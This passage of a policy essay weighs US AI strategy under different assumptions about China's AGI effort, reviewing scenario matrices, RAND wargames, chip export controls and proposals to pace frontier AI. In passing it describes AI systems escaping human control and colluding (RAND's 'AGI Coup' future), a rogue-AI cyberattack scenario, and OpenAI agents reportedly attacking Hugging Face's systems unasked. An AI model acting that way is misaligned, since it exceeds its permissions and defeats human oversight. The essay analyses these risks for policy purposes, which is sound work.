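| 7 | Out of reach | Easy | Racing | Innovate at least as fast as China; help pay for American systems abroad; consider giving safe versions away |
| 8 | Out of reach | Easy | Not racing | Let investment follow expected revenue; compete to make American and allied systems the global standard |

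The "not racing" worlds include those where China has no AGI effort and those where it is a fast follower, though Sullivan and Feldman mostly describe the fast follower. In several of these worlds, Beijing waits for American breakthroughs and then sells cheap versions of them. The matrix also has no separate category for AGI that matches people at most intellectual tasks but never leads to superintelligence.

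### How much China's posture matters

The worlds form four pairs, and the two worlds in each pair differ only in whether China is racing. The difference matters most if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy. In that case, if China is racing, the United States might need a secretive national program and new legal powers, and any agreement to slow down would be fragile. If China is not racing, the United States could proceed at a measured pace and even slow down on its own. Either way, it would have to protect its models and data centers from theft.

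If superintelligence is achievable but easy to copy, China's posture has a limited effect on the advice. Sullivan and Feldman think that if China is racing, the United States should probably "race defensively", matching each advance with new protections. If China is not racing, they find holding back only somewhat more attractive, because the United States could not rule out that China was racing in secret or that someone else would get ahead.

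If AI stays limited and is hard to copy, China racing toward AGI makes research more urgent and reverses part of the advice on exports. With a comfortable lead, the United States could be choosier about what it exported, but in a race it would need to spread its systems abroad before Chinese ones took hold. If AI stays limited and is easy to copy, the United States should compete to spread its systems whether or not China is racing. A race would mainly strengthen the case for public spending and faster innovation.

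Only one of the eight worlds calls for considering a new Manhattan Project, and it requires all three conditions: superintelligence is achievable, catching up is hard and China is racing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these have chances of 50, 40 and 30 percent and don't affect one another. The chance that all three are true is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 percent.

Proof that China was racing would raise this to only 20 percent, which would leave the question of a crash program open. Proof that it wasn't racing would reduce it to zero and settle the question.

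The three conditions probably do affect one another, however. Sullivan and Feldman expect Beijing's choice to depend on how it judges the pace of AI and the difficulty of catching up. Suppose China would race 70 percent of the time if superintelligence were achievable and hard to copy, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. The overall chance of a Chinese race is still 30 percent, but proof of one would now raise the chance of the most dangerous world to

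0.2 × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 47 percent.

If China races to build superintelligence, American officials should treat that as evidence that the technology is near only as far as they trust Beijing's judgment of it. If Chinese leaders were only reacting to American speeches about winning, their race would be poor evidence.

China's posture could also change while a US plan is under way. Sullivan and Feldman think that if the United States reached superintelligence while China wasn't racing, China would probably "flip into racing mode overnight." A US government that had chosen a measured pace would therefore need to plan for a racing China from the moment it reached superintelligence, as well as for the years before.

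### From eight worlds to one strategy

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to start with a base case, the world they think is most likely, and check whether each major proposal makes sense in it. Officials would then look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if they seem unlikely. They would also identify which policies work in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the base case proved false.

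Suppose an official's base case is limited, easily copied AI and a China that isn't racing. A crash program fails the first check, but the official would still have to prepare for a world where the United States might need one, perhaps by deciding in advance whether a single organization or several competing labs would do the work. That decision takes few resources and is easy to reverse.

The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and the National Security Council would test policies against all of them. Intelligence agencies would track how fast AI advances, how quickly rivals copy new abilities, and how Chinese investment shifts. When a different world began to look most likely, senior officials would recommend changes.

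Robust decision making (RDM) has similar aims but requires a model and a definition of failure. Sullivan and Feldman wrote their eight worlds by hand and use neither. They match policies to worlds but don't test any one policy in all eight, so officials would have to do that themselves. Without an agreed definition of failure, officials could disagree about whether a crash program in a world without superintelligence was a failure or expensive insurance.

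Keeping a base case is risky. With the first set of invented numbers, the two most likely worlds each have a 21 percent chance. In both, copying is easy and China isn't racing, but superintelligence is achievable in only one. Whichever one became the base case would have about a four-in-five chance of being wrong. The later steps are meant to limit the damage from a wrong base case, but agencies that had built budgets and programs around it might soon stop treating it as a guess.

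A survey could at least show how widely experts disagree before officials choose a strategy. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* describes a survey in which the Council on Foreign Relations asked foreign policy experts for predictions and plotted the answers across four possible worlds. If experts' answers to Sullivan and Feldman's three questions were scattered across all eight worlds, officials would have good reason not to rely heavily on any one world.

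The eight worlds are also extremes, and a policy can do well at both ends of a range but fail in the middle. Suppose the United States plans to speed up if it detects an all-out Chinese race and to hold back otherwise. This works if China is racing openly or doing nothing. But if China quietly spends enough to stay two months behind, it might never trigger the American response and could still overtake the United States. For such cases, Sullivan and Feldman suggest treating partial Chinese investment as raising the odds of a narrow lag or a surprise. An RDM analysis would include many intermediate levels of Chinese effort and could show at which level the plan begins to fail.

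The matrix has a more serious omission, which is the effect of haste on accidents. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a danger to manage within some of the worlds, and suggest that a later version might separate beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. Policymakers choosing between racing and restraint need that distinction from the start. If haste greatly increases the chance of losing control, the world with the strongest case for a crash program is also one where it could do the most harm. But adding a fourth question would make 16 worlds and a fifth would make 32, which is probably more than a committee could plan for by hand.

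Officials can still use the matrix in a meeting without software, and it helps them discover whether they disagree about a policy or about the future they are assuming. Sullivan ran the White House process for such decisions, so his belief that officials could use the matrix deserves some weight, although he also served in the administration that introduced the chip controls and isn't a neutral judge of them. No completed RDM analysis is available, so the realistic alternative to the matrix is usually a single forecast. Officials could improve the matrix with little effort by adding accident risk, agreeing on a minimum acceptable outcome and then checking whether each policy meets it in every world.

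### RAND's eight AGI futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) also describes eight futures, but sorts them by how centralized AGI development is and who gains power as a result, rather than by China's posture. The RAND team drew on existing research and 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign policy thinkers. It chose futures with large effects over those that seemed most likely.

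| Who gains power | Several developers in a close race | One developer in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and limit rivals' access | The New '90s: rivals trail American AGI by more than a year |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2: China draws level and the United States loses its clear edge | Authoritarian Advantage: AGI suits centralized governments, and China spreads its systems abroad |
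| Neither | The Wild Frontier: AGI becomes cheap, and states can't control who uses it | The AGI Coup: AGI systems escape human control and work together |
| Nobody, because AGI is halted | The Corked Bottle: an accident leads to a treaty, but the United States and China both evade it | Mushroom Cloud Computing: fear of falling behind drives China toward war |

Officials can use the table to find the assumptions behind a future they want or fear, but not to work out what a policy would lead to, because the outcome is built into the table. Pavel and colleagues list the assumptions for each future, borrowing from RAND's assumption-based planning. A long American lead, for example, requires that the United States can keep AGI from spreading, relies little on other countries for the inputs to build it, and can make it safe. If any of these assumptions began to look doubtful, a plan that depended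 on such a lead would need revision.

Two of the futures are especially relevant to a government that is unsure whether China is racing to build AGI. In Authoritarian Advantage, China gains power by using AGI widely in its economy and selling surveillance technology and infrastructure abroad. It doesn't need to invent AGI first, so an American victory in that race might not prevent this outcome.

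In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing American lead makes Chinese leaders fear permanent decline, and they try to seize what they think they need to survive, possibly by threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor under American economic pressure. They note that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and is closely tied to the world economy, which might make it more cautious. Still, an American program could make war more likely by meeting its goal of staying ahead. A comparison that measured success only by the size of the US lead would miss this risk.

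Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so the futures they describe are little help to an official who doubts either. They also caution that most of their interviewees were AI experts, who may have paid more attention to the technology than to other influences on world politics.

### The Two Moonshots exercise

Written scenarios can't show how officials would decide which future they were in. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise provides some evidence, because players had to advise the president while the facts were still in dispute. Predd and colleagues ran it six times. Each time, someone playing the national security adviser led the players in discussing options that their imaginary staffs had prepared.

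In the first round, players received the intelligence report of a $200 billion Chinese AGI program. In the second, a leading American AI company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The players therefore had to judge both a rival's plan and a claim by an American company that stood to gain from being believed.

Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to remove obstacles for American labs, and they considered giving the labs access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to build enough expertise to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to agree on a framework for working with the companies.

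Beyond that, players' recommendations depended on their beliefs about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously players took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players also differed in their estimates of the time left to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

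This fits the comparison of the eight worlds. The players had a report that China was racing, but they still disagreed about how powerful AGI would be and whether a lead would last. Those two issues are close to Sullivan and Feldman's other two questions. The players also disagreed about how much weight to give safety, which the matrix doesn't treat as a separate question.

The exercise can't show how much the Chinese program influenced the players, because every session used the same scenario. RAND could test this by giving some groups only the American company's announcement and comparing their advice with the other groups' advice. If both recommended nearly the same measures, officials would have less reason to delay them until they knew what China was doing.

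### What role-play can show

RAND runs these exercises to help officials prepare for a crisis, and doesn't present them as predictions. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, or about six per scenario. That is a small number for estimating how officials would behave. Even if all six groups in an exercise had made the same choice, and the groups were a random sample, the result would be consistent with almost 40 percent of such groups choosing differently. (If 39 percent would choose differently, the chance of six matching groups would still be about 5 percent.)

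The groups weren't a random sample either. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports who took part in four sessions of another scenario in the same two-hour format. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials. One group was made up entirely of such officials, while another had 11 analysts and one official. A young analyst playing the secretary of defense may reason well but doesn't bear that office's responsibilities, and none of the players face the consequences of the decision.

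Role-play is better at revealing what a government would need to know. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and other machines, kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes nationwide disruption. In the first round, nobody knows who is responsible. Players said that an attack by China would require a forceful response to deter further moves around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with Beijing. The United States couldn't easily do both. The players therefore wanted better ways to identify an attacker and looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

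That resembles the problem of choosing AI policy without knowing China's aims. The players separated steps that fit every explanation from steps that fit only one, and that approach would work there too. But the exercise can't show that any of those steps would succeed, because RAND's designers wrote the second round before the players made their choices in the first. The next scene would have been much the same whether the players' plan was clever or foolish.

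Neither exercise can show how China would react to American policy, because all the players advise the American president and the designers decide what Beijing does. The Intelligence Rising games come closer, because players act as governments and AI companies in both countries and respond to one another's moves. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games over four years. It reports that races were destabilizing and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

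These patterns fit the theory that two countries can end up in a race neither wants. They are weak evidence about Beijing, though, since someone playing China acts on their own idea of what Chinese leaders want. Also, if a game's rules make hasty development dangerous, its players will learn that haste is dangerous whether or not this is true of real AI.

CNAS has recommended that Washington rehearse the decision to block a Chinese AGI effort, including when and how to do it. The exercise would be much more informative if a separate team played China and could choose its own response. The organizers should also include some sessions in which the reported Chinese program doesn't exist, without telling the American players. They could then see how often groups take dangerous action against a race that isn't happening, and what evidence might have stopped them.

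## Which US measures hold up whether or not China is racing

US officials can sort AI measures much as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise sorted their options, by asking how useful each would be if China were racing to AGI, fast-following, or not pursuing it. They also need to know what the US would lose if a measure proved unnecessary, how easily they could undo it, and how Beijing would probably react, since even a measure that seems harmless to US officials could push China toward a race.

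The table rates eleven measures on these four tests. The ratings are judgments, and "negative" means the United States would be better off without the measure.

| Measure | Worth if China is not pursuing / fast-following / racing | Cost if unneeded | Ease of undoing it | Likely effect on Beijing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and data centers | Medium / high / high | Moderate; slows researchers | Easy | Small, unless it means hiding sites | Robust |
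| Government technical expertise | Medium / high / high | Low | Easy | Almost none | Robust |
| Cyber and biological defenses | High / high / high | Moderate, with other uses | Easy | Small, though some research can look offensive | Robust |
| Safety research | High / high / high | Low | Easy | Mildly reassuring | Robust |
| Crisis channel with Beijing | Medium / medium / high | Very low | Easy | Reassuring | Robust |
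| Ready ability to pause | Medium / medium / medium | Low to prepare, high to use | Easy | Reassuring if China can see it | Robust to prepare |
| Chip export controls | Negative / medium / high | Lost sales; a stronger Chinese chip industry | Rules easy, effects hard | Alarming | Depends on China |
| Spreading US systems abroad | High / high / low | Moderate | Partly | Competitive | Depends on China |
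| Centralized national AGI project | Negative / negative / possibly high | Very high | Hard | Very alarming | Plan, don't build |
| Slowing alone | High / medium / negative | Lost benefits and perhaps the lead | Partly | Reassuring or tempting | Depends on China |
| Verified mutual pacing | Medium / high / high | High | Partly | Reassuring | Depends on China's consent |

The first five measures do well mainly because their value depends little on China. Even if China had no AGI effort, American companies would still be building powerful AI, criminals would still try to steal or misuse it, and the AI could still escape its developers' control.

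### Measures that work under every posture

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished system without paying to train it. Good security therefore protects an American lead if the United States races, and stops someone else from taking the model and continuing the work if it holds back. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI (the government's AI testing center) agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility. Strict security slows researchers down, but a lab can relax its rules later, while nobody can recover stolen weights. Protecting weights won't stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers.

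Data centers also need protection against sabotage and power failures. Stronger defenses and backup equipment would provide much of that protection without hiding the sites, a step China could mistake for secret racing.

Government expertise is cheap by comparison. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about 2.5 percent of federal spending on AI research and development in 2025. Hiring may be harder than finding the money. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions Anthropic advertisements for entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. At that salary, $84 million would employ 210 people for a year and leave nothing for computers. CAISI can hire for less because some people will accept lower pay for public service, but it would probably keep losing its best staff to the companies it tests.

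Part of the case for cyber and biological defenses is that they take a long time to build. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise prioritized rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher critical infrastructure and a detailed response plan, and stressed that the government needed all of these before the crisis began. Resilience is also central to Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AGI takes, and to keep its long-term options as wide as possible, which is close to a definition of a robust policy.

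Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and treats resilience as a way to compete. Jackson expects "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems. A country's gain from AI is then what remains after accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that reaches advanced AI second could still gain more than the first.

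As an invented example, suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AGI and loses 30 to such incidents, while the follower starts two years later, gains the same 100 and loses only 10. After *t* years the leader has 70*t* and the follower has 90(*t* − 2), so the follower catches up after nine years. But if the early start also raised the leader's yearly gain to 120, both would net 90 a year and the follower would never catch up. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AGI spreads gradually through the economy, and weakest if the first country to build it can use it to keep improving faster than everyone else. Even then, the leader would want to protect its hospitals and power grid from failures of its own AI.

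Safety research has similar value under all three postures. Martin Chorzempa reports that Chinese labs expect to rely on American alignment work. If so, research published in the United States may also make Chinese systems safer. That would help Americans, because an uncontrolled system could harm both countries wherever it was built. The main risk is that some methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful, which speeds up the competition. Officials can reduce this risk by favoring work on testing, monitoring and containment.

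A crisis channel costs almost nothing. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set one up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. It would be most useful when neither government knew whether an attack came from the other or from an AI system that nobody controlled. But a channel works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Regular exchanges about minor incidents would give officials some practice before a serious one.

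### Is any measure free of regret?

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six archetypal AI strategies and end with several "no-regret" steps that could serve as the foundation for a comprehensive one. Starting with such steps is sensible because work can begin before officials agree on a strategy. Mazarr has elsewhere recommended steps to make American society more competitive. According to the RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, these include AI competence in the public sector, AI skills across society and reforms to cut bureaucracy. A government would have reason to want most of these even if AI stopped improving.

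Strictly speaking, though, no measure is free of regret. Money spent on biological defenses isn't available for anything else, a crisis channel can create false confidence, and a government that feels well protected may take more risks. Even a very good list will probably include a mistake. IFP proposes 23 measures. If each had a 95 percent chance of proving worthwhile and these chances were independent, the chance that all 23 would be worthwhile is

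0.95²³ ≈ 31 percent.

"Low-regret" is therefore the more accurate term, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents IFP's list, uses it in the title. IFP's criteria include that a measure should have low costs or clear benefits even if the risks IFP worries about prove small, and that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. These are good criteria, but the list also contains tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those controls may be wise, but their value depends heavily on what China is doing, and Beijing resents them. Officials most need to debate whether such controls are worthwhile, and calling them low-regret skips that debate.

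### Chip export controls

The United States tightened its chip controls again on November 19, 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule targets a gap in the earlier rules, which covered the shipment of chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries.

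An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. One Nvidia H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a leading lab uses to train a new model. Data centers that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a license.

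The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Most US-headquartered companies are exempt but must accept reporting requirements. The rule formally abolishes most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including an export category for model weights that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That category covered deliberate transfers, so ending it doesn't make theft easier.

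Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a license (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). He said they had ordered few H200s as China tried to build its own chip industry, which he described as "probably many years behind."

The controls' effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how far Chinese AI would have advanced without them. In an essay on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic partly credits them for the democracies' substantial lead in computing power. That fits Brookings' finding that Chinese firms can't match American spending on computing. But Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and gains if they have fewer chips. The chip shortage also gave DeepSeek a strong reason to make its training more efficient. Testers have measured a lag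 of a few months, so having less computing power hasn't kept Chinese labs far behind.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip export controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. If that belief is wrong, the controls are harder to justify. They do the least good if China isn't pursuing AGI, because they would then mostly reduce American companies' sales and slow down Chinese factories and hospitals. If China is fast-following, they may lengthen its lag somewhat. They do the most good if China is racing, because scarce chips would limit how many large training runs its labs could attempt.

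Washington could repeal its chip export controls in a day, but their effects would be harder to undo. Chinese chipmakers that grew under the controls would keep their factories and customers. China's own limits on H200 imports suggest that US firms have already lost part of the market, so the US has less to gain from lifting the controls.

Officials who think China is probably fast-following have a reasonable case for enforcing the current rules well, including on rented chips. They have a weaker case for a much wider ban, which would add the most benefit if China were racing and would give Chinese leaders another reason to race.

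### Spreading American AI abroad

If China isn't racing, or is content to follow, the main contest may be over whose systems the rest of the world uses. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is preparing for a short race to AGI when it should prepare for a long effort to spread AI through its economy. CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States be the "AI partner of choice" for countries that haven't taken sides, while strengthening export controls.

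These two aims can conflict. American companies hope to win over countries like Malaysia and Singapore, and both now need licenses for advanced chips. The exemption for US-headquartered companies helps, but these governments can see that it lets American firms own large data centers on their soil more easily than local firms can. Reliability is another problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A foreign bank or ministry that had built its work around one of them would have good reason to keep a free Chinese model as a backup.

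Exports would matter much less if AGI arrived within two or three years and gave its owner a decisive advantage. They could even do harm, since a data center abroad is harder for Washington to protect and its chips are hard to bring home. Wider use of AI inside the United States is safer than exports under all three postures, as long as it doesn't spread faster than the defenses Jackson recommends.

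### A centralized national project

A national AGI project would bring the leading labs' researchers and chips together under government direction. It makes sense in only one of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, and it does badly on the other tests. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, alarm Beijing more than any other measure in the table, and be as hard to end as the Manhattan Project was after the German threat faded. If China is fast-following, the project would also produce breakthroughs that China could copy.

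Centralizing AGI development has better arguments in its favor than speed. A single project would have fewer sites to guard than several competing labs and would be easier to inspect. It would also end the competition between American companies that Miles Brundage blames for corner-cutting. A government could centralize development and then proceed slowly. But it would be relying on a single technical approach, and whoever controlled a project capable of building AGI would have unusual power over everyone else.

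Officials can draft the legal powers for a project, decide who would be in charge and work out how to pay the companies without starting the project. This would cost a few million dollars at most and could save months if China began an all-out race. Officials should expect the plan to leak, so it should state clearly what evidence would trigger it.

### The call to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "pace" automated AI research, the use of AI systems to improve AI. According to Fortune, the tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

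Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

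The essay dismisses earlier calls for a pause, such as one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Today's models can teach them a great deal, so Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. The plan has three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
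2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law now prevents such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace frontier development more broadly. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to maintain export controls while negotiating with China.

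Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks the proposals in his plan all benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compares evaluators without that backing to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop fraud at the energy company Enron. The plan's call for legislation partly answers this objection, but a leading company that helps write a law can still shape it to its own advantage.

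Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" and asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War.

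Denying China chips makes it harder to secure Beijing's cooperation, though not necessarily impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in the 1970s while Western countries restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. But those limits covered weapons both sides already had in large numbers, whereas Chinese leaders may see a slowdown agreed now as a way to keep China in second place.

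### How much time slowing alone could buy

The American lead limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing AI development without China's help. Suppose the lead is eight months, and American labs slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so China draws level after 16 months. In that time, American labs make the progress that would normally take them eight months, so the slowdown has gained eight months. If American labs slowed to a quarter speed, China would draw level in under 11 months, and the time gained would again be eight months.

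In general, if *L* is the lead and American labs work at a fraction *f* of their normal speed, China catches up after *L*/(1 − *f*) months, and the time gained is

(1 − *f*) × *L*/(1 − *f*) = *L*.

By slowing down alone, the United States can gain at most the length of its lead before China catches up. Recent estimates put China two to eight months behind, so American labs couldn't slow down alone for the year or two Amodei wants without giving up the lead. Amodei's second step has the same limit because it binds only companies in democracies.

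The limit is looser if China is fast-following, since its labs would have less to copy, and it disappears if China isn't pursuing AGI at all. The risk of slowing alone therefore depends on China's posture, and the consequences of misjudging it could be severe. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) also concludes from the game theory that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. That is too strong if it means slowing alone gains nothing, since a few months could be enough to fix a known flaw in a dangerous model.

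### Slowing together

Mutual pacing would remove the limit set by the American lead, but so far the two governments have agreed to much less. In September, they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* had urged officials to use such talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

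Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't launch major military operations on its own. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence but didn't settle on a definition. Neither side has explained how the military agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

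The Shenzhen agreement addresses a real danger, and both countries would want it whether or not China is racing. But it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and neither side can easily check whether a human approved a strike. Bessent said the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. Its main value for pacing may be that the two leaders were willing to make a promise about AI at all. They were due to meet again in mid-December.

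Michael Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also does not try to change the pace of AI development. It is an alternative to MAIM, the mutual threat of sabotage proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would also gather better intelligence, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind and, most importantly, make its society and its AI industry more resilient.

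Much of this plan passes the four tests because its largest part is resilience. The US gives up little by promising not to attack if, as Mazarr argues, a threat to attack wouldn't be credible anyway. For the same reason, the promise may not reassure Beijing much. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will emerge unevenly through many small steps, so that no single moment offers a chance of total dominance. If AI instead suddenly began to improve itself very quickly, each country might doubt that the other would keep its word.

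At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the full text of a treaty that would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but argues that racing would be worse. These drawbacks would be hardest to justify if superintelligence turned out to be decades away.

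The value of mutual pacing therefore depends on whether Beijing would agree and whether each side could catch the other cheating. Neither can be inferred directly from whether China is racing. A fast follower might welcome an agreement that spared it the cost of catching up, or reject one that kept it behind. A racing China might sign to gain time, so the agreement would need inspections from the start.

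### What a ready ability to pause would require

The United States could prepare to pause without deciding to do so. IFP suggests defining pacing as an if-then rule, in which the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading existing AI.

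A working rule would need several things that the United States largely lacks:

- **A measurable threshold.** It might be the share of research decisions that AI makes without human review, or how quickly new models gain dangerous abilities.
- **Legal authority over every leading company.** Otherwise, the careful ones would stop while the rest carried on.
- **A way to check.** Evaluators inside the companies could do part of this, along with reports on large training runs.
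- **Practiced shutdown procedures.** A lab has to be able to stop its agents and save its training runs quickly.
- **Rules for ending the pause.** Companies will resist a pause less if they know what would let them resume.

A mutual pause would also require ways to check China's data centers. IFP recommends a government-industry consortium to develop verification technology, test hardware and build one data center whose use outsiders could fully verify. Intelligence agencies would work on ways to monitor China's computing power without its cooperation.

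IFP based its proposals partly on evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, task length would grow about 11-fold during a two-year program to develop verification, or about 100-fold at METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. Verification tools ready in two years might therefore arrive after the systems they were meant to govern.

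Preparing to pause is much cheaper than pausing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a $40 billion data center that will be obsolete in five years. Leaving it idle for three months would waste $2 billion of its value. If the company could use three-quarters of the chips to serve customers or run safety tests, the loss would fall to $500 million. Delaying new medicines and other benefits would be a larger loss, though nobody can estimate it well.

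A president could also misuse the ability to pause by threatening a company for political reasons, or a company might lobby for a threshold that only its competitors would cross. Congress could reduce these risks by writing the threshold into law, requiring evidence from outside the White House, and limiting each pause to a few months unless officials justified an extension. China should be able to see most of these preparations, which would show it that the US could keep a promise to slow down.

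### The case against hedging

A supporter of racing could accept every argument for the robust measures and still consider the package a mistake. If AI is starting to improve itself, a lead of a few months could soon become too large to close. Time that researchers spend on security checks and chips that labs divert to evaluations would then reduce that lead. The United States could build better defenses later, using the more capable AI it had developed. Amodei, who opposes an unrestrained race, likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI.

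This argument holds only if the lead is decisive and the winner can control the system. Even a country that races would need at least part of the package, because China could steal the system if its weights were not secured. The argument is stronger against preparing slowly than against preparing at all, and it gives officials a good reason to drop any measure that delays American labs without clearly reducing a danger.

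The case for restraint is harder to answer. Security, expertise and defenses don't limit how fast companies develop AI, and may even make the race look safe enough to continue. If Amodei is right about what AI agents could do within a year, new guidelines and a larger testing institute won't be enough. An uncontrolled AI would be just as dangerous whether an American or Chinese lab built it, so learning more about China wouldn't reduce the danger. Restraint also has public support. In an October 2026 poll that josefely cites, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

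Both sides can also object that hedging achieves too little of what they want. A compromise works well when half the effort brings at least half the benefit, but that isn't always the case. Suppose China will reach a decisive capability in 24 months, while an all-out American effort would take 20 months and a moderate one 30. The moderate effort would cost a great deal and still lose. Likewise, if making AGI safe takes two extra years, a three-month slowdown might bring no benefit.

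This objection would defeat a package that combined half a race with half a pause, but most of the robust measures are useful at either extreme. A country needs secure weights if it races and expert inspectors if it pauses. The measures are meant to keep the choice between racing and restraint open, so someone will eventually have to make it. Chorev and Predd expect that some measures that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight. In the hedged package, the most likely example is the ability to pause, because it takes the longest to build and has the least support from companies.

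Officials who adopt the package should therefore fund verification and pause procedures first, and set a date for a full rehearsal with the leading labs. If the rehearsal failed, they would know they were relying on restraint they couldn't deliver, and would have to fix the procedures quickly or limit the riskiest automated research before it reached the threshold.
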